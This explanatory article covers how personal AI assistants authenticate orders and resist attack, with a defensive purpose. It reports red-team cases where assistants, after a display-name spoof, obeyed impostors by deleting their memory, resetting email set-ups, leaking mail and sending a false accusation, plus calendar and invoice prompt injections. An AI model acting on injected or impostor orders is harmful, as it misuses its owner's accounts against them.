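# Authorisation and review of actions delegated to personal AI assistants

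## How does an order given on one device become an action on another?

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files and devices. Its user can type an order into a phone app, WhatsApp or Slack, and the assistant carries it out elsewhere: on a home computer, on a machine in a company's data centre, or inside an online account such as a mailbox. Shivam, in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, defines it as a system that understands what the user wants, plans the steps and uses connected applications to complete them. A chatbot, by contrast, mostly stays within its conversation, and older voice assistants relied on predefined commands. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* stresses two other differences, that a personal assistant can start work on a schedule or a trigger with nobody typing, and that it keeps a lasting profile of its user.

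An assistant's principal is the person on whose authority it acts. When the principal sits at the computer, gives the order and watches the result, few questions of authority come up. When the order comes from another device, such as a phone, the computer receives only indirect evidence of who gave it, and that person learns what happened mainly from the assistant's own report.

The consumer products are recent. Lindy dates from early 2024 and Manus from early 2025, but the present wave began in November 2025, when the developer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, which users had to install and run themselves. In mid-March 2026, Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets a phone hand tasks to its Claude assistant on a desktop computer. A week later, Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced that Claude could also operate the desktop's mouse, keyboard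 and screen while the user was away. Gizmodo (2026) reported that Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May. On 29 July, *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), from Google's Australian team, promised it to AI Pro subscribers in Australia within weeks.

Grok Bot entered public beta in August. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, on phones and the web, with a free tier (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). The move from a command-line installation to a free phone app had taken about ten months. Users downloaded Muse more than 2.5 million times within weeks, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Hindustan Times. Amazon had blocked it from its shopping site by 20 September. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September (Riley, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, 2026).

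### One order, step by step

Suppose a user on a train texts the assistant, "Send Dana the signed lease from my desktop." A person or a program could check this order at several points on its way. There are two kinds of check. Authentication establishes who sent the order, and authorisation establishes whether that sender may have the action done. An order can pass the first and fail the second, for example when the assistant recognises a flatmate's phone but the flatmate isn't allowed to send the lease.

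1. The text leaves the phone through a channel, which is the app, messaging service or voice line that carries an order to the assistant. The messaging service can confirm that the message came from the user's account. It cannot confirm whose thumb typed it. The phone's screen lock is therefore the first identity check, and the assistant has no control over it.

2. A gateway receives the message. This is the program that takes in messages from the channels and passes them to the assistant. It can compare the sender with those whom the principal has approved, usually in a one-time step called pairing, and a message from an unknown number should get no further.

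3. The gateway hands the text to a language model, along with the earlier conversation, stored notes about the user and a list of tools, meaning functions that the model may ask for. The model cannot open a file itself. It writes a request, the surrounding software runs the request, and the result goes back to the model as more text, round after round: look for files with "lease" in the name, open the likeliest one, find Dana's address. Software can record at this step where each piece of text came from.

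4. Each of those requests is a tool call, and before running one the software can compare it with what the principal has permitted. Is this folder within bounds? May the assistant send mail at all, and to this address? The software can also put a confirmation on the phone that names the file and the recipient. After this step nobody gets to inspect the whole action before it happens.

5. The host, which is the computer, phone or cloud machine that carries out the action, opens the file and submits the email. Its operating system checks whether the assistant's software may read the file, and the mail provider checks that the login is valid. Both checks concern the user's own rights. Neither can establish whether the user asked for this email.

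6. A reply travels back to the phone: sent to Dana. The user can now notice that it was the wrong Dana, or last year's lease, though for an email that is rather late. The reply needs an identity check too, since it tells whoever is holding the phone something about the user's affairs.

*Gateway architecture*, from OpenClaw's documentation, describes how a working system handles part of this. When an app connects to the gateway and sends the assistant a request, it first gets an acknowledgement with a run number, then a stream of progress events, and finally a status with a summary. Requests that have effects in the world must carry a unique key, and the gateway keeps a short-lived record of recent keys. If the connection drops while the train is in a tunnel and the app sends its request again, the gateway can detect the repeat, and Dana should not get the lease twice. The gateway does not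 replay progress events that the app missed, though, so the app has to refresh to get the current status.

These checks do not establish what the user meant. The user may know two people called Dana, and the desktop may hold both an unsigned draft and the signed copy. Even when an order is authenticated and authorised, the assistant can still send the wrong document to the wrong person. The user has little chance of catching this ordinary mistake in time unless a confirmation shows the actual file and address.

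### Borrowed authority

The assistant has no right of its own to the lease. The user lends it that right, which is called delegation. A delegated permission has a scope, which is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. "Send mail as me, to anyone, until further notice" has a much larger scope than "read my documents folder".

Delegation cannot give the assistant more authority than the principal has. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on persistent personal agents, gives the example of a project manager's assistant that learns of a serious defect on launch day. The assistant could postpone the internal launch, update the shared schedule and notify the teams that relied on the old date. It could not waive the engineers' objection or change a promise that the sales team had made to a customer, because the project manager had no authority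 to make those decisions. The paper also places Muse, dots and similar products in a transition from users who steer each key decision to users who step in at a few checkpoints. It argues for this view without measuring how people use the products. If the view is right, the permissions a user sets beforehand will matter more, because the user will be present for fewer decisions.

Several parties may have to agree before a permission takes effect. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes between connecting an account, the rights that the account's provider grants, and the settings that determine when ChatGPT may read from the account or act in it. An employer's policy may also apply. For the lease, the user must have connected a mailbox, the mail provider must have granted the right to send, and the assistant's own settings must allow sending, with or without asking the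 user first. Changing the assistant's settings does not change the connection or the rights granted by the provider.

The risks of lending authority to a program were clear long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes the standard case. A computer-services company ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, for its customers on a shared machine. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept statistics there on how customers used the programming language. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

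The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that had installed it, and its request to open a file did not indicate which authority it was using. Nobody had broken in, and the operating system handled the request correctly. A confused deputy, in Hardy's sense, is a program that uses its legitimate authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. His remedy was for the customer to pass the compiler a capability instead of a bare file name. A capability is a token that both identifies the file and carries the customer's own right to write to it, so a customer with no right to the billing file would have no such token to pass.

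An assistant can end up in the same position as the compiler. While looking for Dana's address, it might open an email from a stranger that asks for copies of any signed documents. The stranger has no authority over the lease, but the assistant acts with the user's authority. If the model treats the stranger's request as an order, the mail provider receives a valid request from the user's own account and has no reason to refuse it. This is called prompt injection, in which the model treats text in material the assistant reads as an order. Shivam lists emails, documents and websites as places where an attacker can hide such text.

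An assistant is harder to guard than Hardy's compiler in one respect. The compiler took file names from its customers in a known place, which a careful programmer could guard. A language model receives the user's order, the file names, the stranger's email and its own earlier notes as one run of text. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are also text that the model has to interpret and can misread. It therefore seems unwise to rely on the model alone to decide who is entitled to what.

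The older principle of least privilege limits the damage when the deputy does get confused. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the harm from an accident or an error. A compiler with permission to write only to its statistics file could not have destroyed the bills. For the lease, least privilege would mean permission to read one file and send one message to one address, and the permission would lapse once the message was sent.

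Nobody knows at the outset which file that is. The user wrote "the signed lease" to avoid looking up the folder and file name, so the assistant has to search fairly widely to find out what the words refer to. A short order therefore needs broad permission to search, but not equally broad permission to act, and some products separate the two. Meta lets Muse's users choose whether the assistant may only read their mail or may also send it on their behalf (Meta, 2026). Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported that when dots do background research nobody has asked for, OpenAI restricts their tools to reading, so they cannot send messages, change an app's content or control the user's browser or computer.

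A read-only assistant can still take in a stranger's instructions, but it has fewer ways to act on them. Read-only access protects less if the assistant keeps those instructions in memory, because it could then act on them in a later task that allows it to send messages.

### A gateway of one's own

Current products arrange the six steps in three main ways. The arrangement largely determines where the credentials are stored, what keeps running after the user leaves, and which devices the assistant can reach.

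OpenClaw users run the gateway themselves. It is a single long-running program on the user's own machine that maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging services. The logins for those services are therefore stored on that machine, along with the record of which devices the owner has approved. The model can run locally or be hosted by a company. If a company hosts it, the text of the order and whatever the assistant reads while carrying it out are sent to that company, even though the user hosts the gateway.

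If the gateway runs on the desktop that holds the lease, the order is easy to carry out, because tools in the main session run directly on the host unless the owner sets up a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access. This also means that a misled assistant is working on the same machine as everything else the user keeps there. Other devices can join as what the project calls nodes, and each node declares the commands it offers, such as taking a picture, recording the screen or reporting a location. The user can therefore give orders from a phone, and the assistant can also act on that phone.

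The gateway runs as long as its host is on, and the operating system can restart it automatically after a crash. The documented checks on who may connect are fairly thorough. Every connecting device presents an identity and signs a fresh challenge, and a new device needs approval before the gateway issues it a token for later use. But the gateway can automatically approve a connection from the same machine, and one setting removes the shared password, which the documentation warns against on any public or untrusted network. The project's developers intend OpenClaw for a single operator and advise that operator to treat incoming messages as untrusted. The person who benefits from the assistant is therefore also its security administrator, and many people who would like to use one have no training for that job.

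### A phone paired with a desktop

Claude Dispatch runs tasks on the user's computer, but Anthropic supplies the apps on both the phone and the computer. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* describes one continuous conversation that the user can reach from either device. Claude does the task on the desktop, sends the outcome to the phone, and notifies the user when it has finished or needs approval. It normally reports the result without showing every step, so the user on the train would learn that the lease had been sent but would have to open the session to see how Claude had found it.

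An order sent from the phone uses the files, connectors (links to services such as Slack or Google Drive) and plugins that the user has already set up on the desktop, so the phone needs no permissions of its own. Where no connector exists for a task, Claude can control the browser, mouse and keyboard directly, after asking permission for each new application. It may then be using any account the user is logged in to. Anthropic notes that this has different safety properties, because the clicks and keystrokes bypass the connectors and the permission checks on files. Software can check a tool call that reads "attach this file and send it to Dana" against a rule, but a click at a certain point on the screen is much harder to judge.

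Everything stops if the desktop goes to sleep or someone closes the Claude app. Anthropic also offers cloud sessions, which run on its servers and continue when the computer is off, but they cannot reach a lease stored only on the desktop while it is off. One modest benefit of this dependence is that a user at home can halt the whole chain by shutting the lid, though a user on the train cannot.

Anthropic warns that a manipulated instruction or a phishing link could set off a chain of actions on the desktop that the user cannot easily undo. It advises people to connect the two devices only if they are comfortable with "what they could do, not just what you intend them to do". That is the right test for a delegated permission, but it is hard to apply, because users must imagine what someone else could do with everything the desktop can reach.

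### A computer in the cloud

Muse, dots and Gemini Spark instead run on a host in the company's data centre. Meta gives each Muse user a dedicated virtual machine, a software-defined computer kept apart from those of other users, and keeps the credentials for connected services in secure storage there. Meta states that Muse can use a password without seeing it, and that a separate program called the Sentinel must approve whatever leaves the machine. OpenAI makes a similar promise about saved passwords for dots. Hiding a password from the model prevents the model from leaking it, but the model can still be tricked into misusing the account that the password opens, as in the confused deputy problem.

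Spark is a little different because much of what it works on is already in Google's own services. It runs on Google's cloud machines and connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets with no setup, so users don't give it any new passwords for them. It can also take tasks by email at a dedicated Gmail address, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026). Email is convenient, but strangers routinely use it to contact people too.

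Muse, dots and Spark all keep working after the user has closed the app or locked the phone, but they can't always reach files on the user's own computer. Meta's launch statement lists a browser and connected apps among the things Muse can use but doesn't mention a link to local files, so the lease would already have to be in a connected mailbox or storage account. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* explains that a dot's cloud computer is separate from the user's machine by default, but that the user can explicitly permit the dot to work there too. Duke University (2026) reported in May that Google planned to give Spark access to local files through its macOS app over the summer of 2026. Even with such access, an assistant has to wait if the computer is asleep.

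The separation protects whatever the user keeps at home, because a dot tricked by a stranger's email cannot read a desktop the user never linked. But the company running the service looks after the mailboxes and logins of a very large number of people, so a flaw in its system can expose accounts whose owners did nothing careless. An outside researcher found one such flaw in Muse that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, with the emails and files on it, and Meta initially gave it the third-highest of its five severity ratings, according to an internal report that The Information obtained and Hindustan Times summarised. Meta plans a further version of Muse later in 2026 that will shut out even Meta by encrypting the whole machine with a key only the user holds, which implies that Meta can get in for now.

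## How does the assistant know who is giving the order?

A language model cannot tell from the words of an order who typed them. "Send Dana the signed lease" reads the same whether it comes from the tenant, the tenant's flatmate or a stranger who has copied the tenant's profile picture. The software around the model has to rely on the information the channel delivers with the text, some of which is much stronger evidence of the sender's identity than the rest.

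| What comes with the order | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account login | The app holds a session that began with the right password or passkey | Who is holding the device now, and whether someone has copied the session |
| Phone number | The message came from the messaging account registered to that number | Phone companies reassign numbers, and thieves sometimes get a number moved to their own SIM card |
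| Stable user ID | The message came from the same account as earlier messages | Whether the rightful owner still controls the account |
| Display name | What the sender typed into the profile | Almost everything, since anyone can type the same name |
| Voice | Someone, or a loudspeaker, produced the sounds | Recordings, imitations, cloned voices and other people in the room |

A stable user ID is a number that a service such as Discord assigns to an account at sign-up and never changes, even if the display name does. It is the most useful of these identifiers for an assistant that takes orders by chat. Voice is the weakest except for the display name, at least without a separate check of the speaker. OpenClaw offers wake words on Apple devices and continuous listening on Android, but a wake word does not identify who said it.

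All of this evidence concerns accounts, devices and sounds, so identifying the person behind them always requires an inference. A user ID also helps only if the gateway already has the right one on file, so somebody must first establish which account belongs to the principal.

### Letting a sender in

An OpenClaw security page from when the project was named Clawdbot attributes most failures to simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". The page puts identity first, then limits on where the assistant may act, and the model last, on the assumption that someone will manage to manipulate the model.

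Suppose the flatmate finds the assistant on WhatsApp and writes to it. Under the default policy described in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the gateway replies with a short pairing code and does not process the message. The flatmate has to get the code to the owner. Once the owner approves it with a command at the gateway, the flatmate's account joins the allowlist, the stored list of senders whose messages the assistant will accept. The code expires after an hour, and the gateway does not resend it if the flatmate writes again. The gateway also keeps at most three requests waiting per channel, presumably so that strangers can't overwhelm the owner with them.

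An owner can also choose a stricter policy that blocks unknown senders without offering them a code, or turn private messages off. To open the assistant to everyone, the owner must add a wildcard to the allowlist. An owner could easily miss that the wildcard also lets anyone on the channel use the assistant's typed control commands. An empty allowlist has the same effect on commands.

The code usefully ties the approval to one account, but it cannot establish whose account that is. If a stranger writes "it's your sister, I've got a new phone, here's the code" and the owner believes it, the gateway will record the stranger as an approved sender.

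Approving a sender may also give that person more access than the owner expects. By default, OpenClaw routes every private message, from every approved sender and channel, into one main session, so that the owner can start a conversation on one device and continue it on another. An owner who approves the flatmate and keeps this default therefore seems to give the flatmate access to the owner's own conversation and tools. The documentation recommends separate sessions once several people can write to the assistant, and the project's security audit command gives the same advice when it detects messages from several people.

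For group chats, the owner must decide which groups the assistant will take part in and which members may give it orders. The gateway checks the group and sender lists before it checks whether the message mentions the assistant, so someone who isn't on the sender list can't bypass it by replying to the assistant. OpenClaw advises owners to judge a group by its membership. Letting any member give orders is normal in a private group of family or friends, but a group that strangers can join needs a sender list.

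GitLab's *GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4* (2026), a security advisory from March, describes how approval for private messages for a time wrongly counted as approval in groups. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) describes the same problem in one channel, BlueBubbles, where a sender approved only for private messages could pass the group check. The project treated this as an inconsistency in authorisation, not as a breach of a boundary between hostile users. That seems fair for software meant for a single operator, since the owner had already approved these senders for private messages, but they still gained a permission in groups that nobody had granted them.

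Products that link a phone to a desktop can avoid much of this because strangers cannot message them. In Claude Dispatch, Anthropic supplies the app at both ends, so the risk depends on who can access the link between them. OpenClaw's gateway, by contrast, can take messages from more than twenty services, most of which let anybody contact anybody.

A link between a phone and a computer generally relies on a shared account, a QR code, or both. With a shared account, the user signs in on both devices, and the company's server matches them. The user has no code to give to the wrong person, but anyone who breaks into the account may also gain access to the link. With a QR code, the computer displays a one-time secret, the phone's camera reads it, and the devices use it to set up lasting credentials. The person pairing the phone must normally be able to see the computer's screen, which is decent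 evidence that they have access to the computer, and better evidence than a text code that someone can read out over the telephone. But it only shows that they had access at the time of pairing. A visitor who spends a minute at an unlocked computer can also scan the code, and the link will last until somebody revokes it.

### Six assistants and twenty testers

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, examines what an assistant does when people other than its owner can talk to it. The team ran six OpenClaw assistants, each on its own virtual machine with its own email account. Four used the language model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The assistants had unrestricted access to the command line and no limits on their tools. Each had an owner, the person who administered it, and took part in a Discord server where other people could also write to it. Over two weeks,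 twenty AI researchers talked to the assistants and tried to make them misbehave.

The assistants carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful. One researcher had Mira and Doug, the two Claude-based assistants, list directories, create and transfer files, and run commands without their owner's involvement. Another told an assistant named Ash that time was short and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. After a further request, it also returned the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

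To test how the assistant handled private data, the researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the ordinary correspondence of an invented owner. The assistant refused a direct request for the number, but when a non-owner asked for the full email, it handed over everything unredacted. Its refusal had depended on how the request was worded and, it seems, hardly at all on whether the person was entitled to the owner's mail.

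A confirmation protects the owner only if it comes from the owner. Ash did once ask before acting, but it asked a researcher who was not its owner. She wanted it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole mail set-up and did so once she confirmed. The owner had to reinstall the assistant's email connection, and the secret email was still in the mailbox on the provider's site.

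The display-name case is the most instructive for designers. A researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users until it refused to deal with that account and referred such requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed the account's display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the user ID, which had not changed, and refused. Next the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as its owner based on the name and the tone of the messages. It then followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its own name and reassign administrative access.

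The impostor's account had the same ID in both channels, so the ID that exposed the impostor the first time should still have been available the second time, but Ash didn't check it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the assistant's standing instructions, which they describe as a partial remedy that works only within Discord. It also relies on the model to compare the IDs, which the model did in one conversation but not in the next. A few lines of ordinary code in the gateway could compare them every time.

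After the two weeks, a researcher used the same impersonation to get Ash to send its entire mailing list an invented accusation against a named man. Several recipients got in touch within minutes to ask about it.

Mira and Doug faced the opposite claim. A researcher emailed them from his own address, saying that he was their real owner and that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both correctly refused to believe him, but they settled the matter by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and a thief in control of that account would also have said yes. They also rejected the researcher's offer of a photograph or answers to personal questions as proof, Doug because the claimant was choosing his own test. That reasoning is sound against an impostor, but it would also have shut out a real owner who had lost the account, so an owner needs to arrange a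 way to regain access before anything goes wrong.

Shapira and colleagues write that they set out to show that such failures exist, for which one example is enough, and not to estimate how common they are. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them succeeded through a new channel. The paper does not document every unsuccessful attempt, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it. Results also differed between assistants that ran on the same model. When one researcher asked both Mira and Doug to move a file, Mira complied and Doug refused.

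The study's conditions were also more permissive than a careful owner would allow. The researchers deliberately let non-owners in and removed the limits on tools, whereas a strict allowlist would have blocked some of these messages before the model read them. The study is good evidence that a model can mistake a stranger for its owner once the gateway has let the stranger through, but it did not test how often strangers get through ordinary users' gateways.

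### When the intruder holds the owner's token

An intruder who has the control token does not need to persuade the assistant to act, as the testers did. A control token is a string of characters that an app sends in place of a password, so that the user need not log in for every request. With the usual kind, the gateway or server treats anyone who sends a valid token as the owner, because it has no other way to recognise the owner.

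OpenClaw had a serious flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-25253. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits André Baptista and Mav Levin with the discovery. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the web page for managing the gateway accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it, and sent the owner's stored token to that address as soon as the page loaded. One click on a malicious link could therefore give the token to an attacker, who could then connect to the real gateway, loosen its sandbox and tool rules, and run commands on the owner's machine.

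Some owners had configured the gateway to accept connections only from the machine it ran on. That did not protect them, because the connection came from their own browser on that machine. The pairing codes and allowlists did not help either, because they govern who may write to the assistant over a messaging service, and the token gave access to the controls behind them.

The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gave the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 and reported that the project released a fix on 30 January, two days before the flaw appeared in the public catalogue. On 3 February CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as being at the proof-of-concept stage and rated the technical impact "total", according to GCVE (2026). A proof of concept shows that the attack works but is not evidence that anyone was attacked.

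Some owners exposed their credentials without any such flaw. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, did a cursory search and found hundreds of OpenClaw management pages open to the internet. Where the page was misconfigured, a visitor could read the configuration file, including every credential the assistant used, and then write to the owner's contacts as the owner. O'Reilly added that such an intruder could also filter or rewrite what the assistant displayed to its owner. The tenant in the lease example could then no longer rely on reading the reply as a last safeguard.

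Muse's Mac app had a related weakness, which the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed on 21 September 2026. Columbus reported in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026) that malware already running under the user's account could change an undocumented setting so that the app sent dictated speech and its authentication token to the attacker's server. The malware needed no special permission from macOS. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* adds that the user had to be using dictation, and that the attacker could reach other services only if the user had connected them.

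Wardle then used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. The session belonged to the Mac app, but it could reach the iPhone because the user had linked the two devices. As Columbus notes, the attack did not defeat Meta's protections for the passwords stored in its cloud. However, an attacker who can give the assistant orders as the user has little need for those passwords.

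Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs accurately described the flaw as a local escalation of privilege, not a remote attack. An attacker first had to get software running on the Mac, so ordinary users had less reason to worry. Wardle confirmed that the fix worked but pointed out that attackers often trick people into pasting a harmful command into their own computers, which would have been enough to exploit the flaw. Malware can do plenty of damage on a Mac without Muse, but Muse left an intruder with less to build by providing a ready-made helper with access to the user's accounts and phone.

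### Stronger evidence, and what gets past it

Checking stable identifiers in the gateway's own code would have stopped the false Chris in both channels, and it adds almost no overhead. It fails when someone takes over the real account, because the ID stays the same. It also needs separate setup for each service, since a Discord ID doesn't identify anyone on WhatsApp. OpenClaw lets an owner declare that several accounts belong to one person and merge their conversations. This is convenient, but anyone who takes over the least protected of those accounts then joins the owner's conversation.

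Device-bound keys are meant to stop attackers from using stolen tokens. The phone generates a secret key that stays inside a protected chip, and the server sends a fresh challenge that only that key can sign. A copied token is then useless on another machine, provided the server requires the signature whenever someone presents the token. The protection is weaker against malware on the device itself, which may be able to get the device to sign. A device key might have forced Wardle's hypothetical attacker to work through the victim's Mac rather than from anywhere in the world, but it would not have kept the attacker from reaching the iPhone.

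A service can also require a fresh login, for example with a face scan or a passkey, immediately before a sensitive action such as a payment or the approval of a new device. This stops an intruder who has taken over the owner's session but can't pass the new check. Software outside the model must enforce the check, or a persuasive message could convince the assistant to skip it. Fresh logins are awkward for assistants that are meant to work while the user is asleep. Either the task waits until morning or the user approves it in advance, in which case the login shows who set up the task but not who might have altered it since.

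Giving each sender a separate session keeps one person's conversation out of another's, so the flatmate could not ask what the tenant had discussed with the assistant that morning and get the answer from a shared history. OpenClaw states that this separates conversations but does not restrict what the assistant can do on the host. It recommends separate gateways for people who may actively work against one another. Separate sessions also have a drawback, shown by the false Chris: the assistant's suspicion of a sender does not carry over to a new conversation. A gateway could apply a block on a user ID across all sessions without carrying over the conversation itself.

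The hardest case needs no technical skill. The tenant leaves the phone unlocked on the kitchen table, and the flatmate picks it up and asks the assistant for the lease. The account, the number and the user ID are all correct. The device key signs the challenge because the device is the right one, and the message arrives in the tenant's own session. Only a fresh check of the person could stop this. A face scan would work, but a passcode would not if the flatmate has often seen the tenant type it. Few people would put up with a face scan for every email, so for ordinary requests the assistant will usually mistake the flatmate for the tenant.

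## Can a message the assistant merely reads become an order?

Suppose the tenant passes a face scan and asks the assistant what is on the calendar today. One of today's entries is an invitation from a stranger, and the assistant has to read its title to answer. The model receives that title together with the tenant's own words. If the model treats the title as an order, this is a prompt injection, and no check on the tenant's identity can catch it because the tenant did make the original request.

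A stranger doesn't need a pairing code to send text that the assistant may read, because almost anyone can email the user and, depending on the user's settings, send calendar invitations. Web pages, shared documents and phone notifications also contain text written by other people.

The text in the invitation's title can then lead to an action on a different device. When the tenant asks about the calendar, the assistant fetches the invitation with the tenant's login. The model reads the title and writes a tool call, perhaps for the desktop at home or for the heating. The gateway forwards the call because it comes from the owner's session. The desktop then receives a valid command from an assistant that the tenant linked to it months ago. It never receives the invitation, so it can't tell where the command originated.

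*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) traces the danger to four features that such assistants combine in one loop: they take in untrusted material, continue tasks on their own, accept add-on tools, and have access to files and accounts. While hidden text can make a chatbot give a bad answer, it can make an assistant with all four features fetch a secret and send it to someone.

### Invitations that opened windows

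In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this route on Google's Gemini web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, all of which people already used. They used only their own accounts. The attacker in their study knows the victim's email address and can send an invitation, an email or a shared document, but has no access to the model and no special equipment.

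Gemini split its work among several agents, here meaning model-driven components with their own tools. One read the calendar, another controlled Google Home devices, and a third opened apps on the phone. An orchestrator, the component that interacted with the user, selected which agents to run. Google had anticipated some of the danger, so only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its working context private. But the calendar agent had to pass the day's events to the orchestrator, including any malicious event title. The harmful action often came a turn later, after a routine reply from the user, so a check made only when Gemini read the calendar would have missed it.

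In this way the researchers opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights in a flat. On Android phones they started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location, and sent out the titles of six meetings. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android.

The paper lists 14 scenarios, three of which are not new demonstrations. The researchers argue from their other results that phishing and a self-spreading email worm would work, and they cite an earlier blog post for disinformation planted in Gemini's long-term memory. They rated all 14 using a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. The method combines the worst harm an attack could do with a likelihood score. The Zoom stream, the open windows, the theft of emails and the worm were rated critical. Two other scenarios were rated very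 high, four high, three medium and one low. The paper gives the share rated high or worse as 73%, although ten out of 14 is 71%.

The likelihood score depends on the skill, equipment, time and knowledge an attacker needs and on what the victim has to do. Every scenario except phishing got the top grade, because they all used much the same method. The score therefore measures how easy the attacks were, not how many users would suffer one.

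The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google replied that it had accelerated work already under way, and listed wider use of confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It tested these measures internally by re-running the original attacks with many variations. Google called the scenarios theoretical in its statement, although the researchers had the attacks on video.

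Nassi and colleagues estimated that their own countermeasures, which partly overlapped with Google's, would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and perhaps months of preparation. A later test gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that the firm Miggo Security had got Gemini to expose private meeting data and create deceptive events by hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation's description. According to Android Authority, this worked despite the changes Google had made after the earlier study. Google then added further protections, and SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) described the flaw as mitigated.

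Both tests predate Gemini Spark, so they do not measure how well Spark resists such invitations. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, writes that developers cannot solve this problem once and then stop working on it.

### Training a model to rank its sources

One family of defences aims to make the model harder to mislead. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training a model to prioritise instructions from the service's developer over those from the user, and the user's instructions over any in a web page or a tool's output. The trained model should then ignore an instruction in an email that conflicts with the user's request. Related methods train the model to disregard all instructions in the part of its input reserved for data.

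Training a model to resist injected instructions requires no change to the software around it, and does seem to help against familiar attacks. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tried an indirect injection on OpenClaw with several models, and only Claude and Qwen resisted it consistently. The paper suggests that their developers had trained them specifically for this. *ClawGuard* (2026) found that text planted in web pages and local files largely fails against the strongest models, but that add-on skills and external tool servers remained effective ways to attack them.

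Training only makes a model less likely to obey a stranger. CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* describes a test in which Heng Chuansong and his team at the security firm Cloudsine gave an assistant in a simulated bank an invoice with instructions in white text that a person would not see. The assistant redirected the payment, although the team did not consider the system especially vulnerable.

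An assistant's resistance to planted instructions can also depend on the kind of task. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an assistant everyday jobs in simulated services such as a bank and a travel agency, and plants hostile text in what it reads. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, let 1.9% of attacks succeed on AgentDojo and 9.0% on the more open-ended jobs in *AgentDyn* (2026).

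Most published scores come from fixed attacks, which make defences look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who keeps rewriting the planted text. Over six rounds, a language model revises the text, given only how often each version worked. PIGuard, a filter that scans incoming text for injections, had stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini. The rewritten attacks got past it 28% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model, and the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. But a real attacker can also revise failed attacks, so a good score against a fixed list is weak evidence of safety.

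### A planner that never reads the invoice

Other designs assume that hidden text will sometimes mislead the model, and they limit the consequences. The best known is CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

Suppose the tenant writes, "Pay the plumber's invoice that came this morning," but someone has doctored the invoice to include hidden instructions for the assistant to pay a different account.

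CaMeL gives the tenant's sentence to a planner, a language model that never sees the invoice. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches this morning's email from the plumber, extracts the amount and the account number, and calls the payment tool with them. The hidden text cannot add a step, because the planner finishes the program before any model reads the email.

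An interpreter then runs the program as ordinary software. At the extraction step, it passes the invoice to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return values in the requested form. The hidden text may well mislead this model, which might return the fraudster's account number. But the model cannot make a payment or send instructions back to the planner.

This separation alone would still let the tenant pay the wrong person, because the program would correctly call the payment tool but with a false account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and the labels stay with the value throughout the program. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version, a value computed from several sources takes the label of the least trusted one, so copying or reformatting the account number does not make it trusted.

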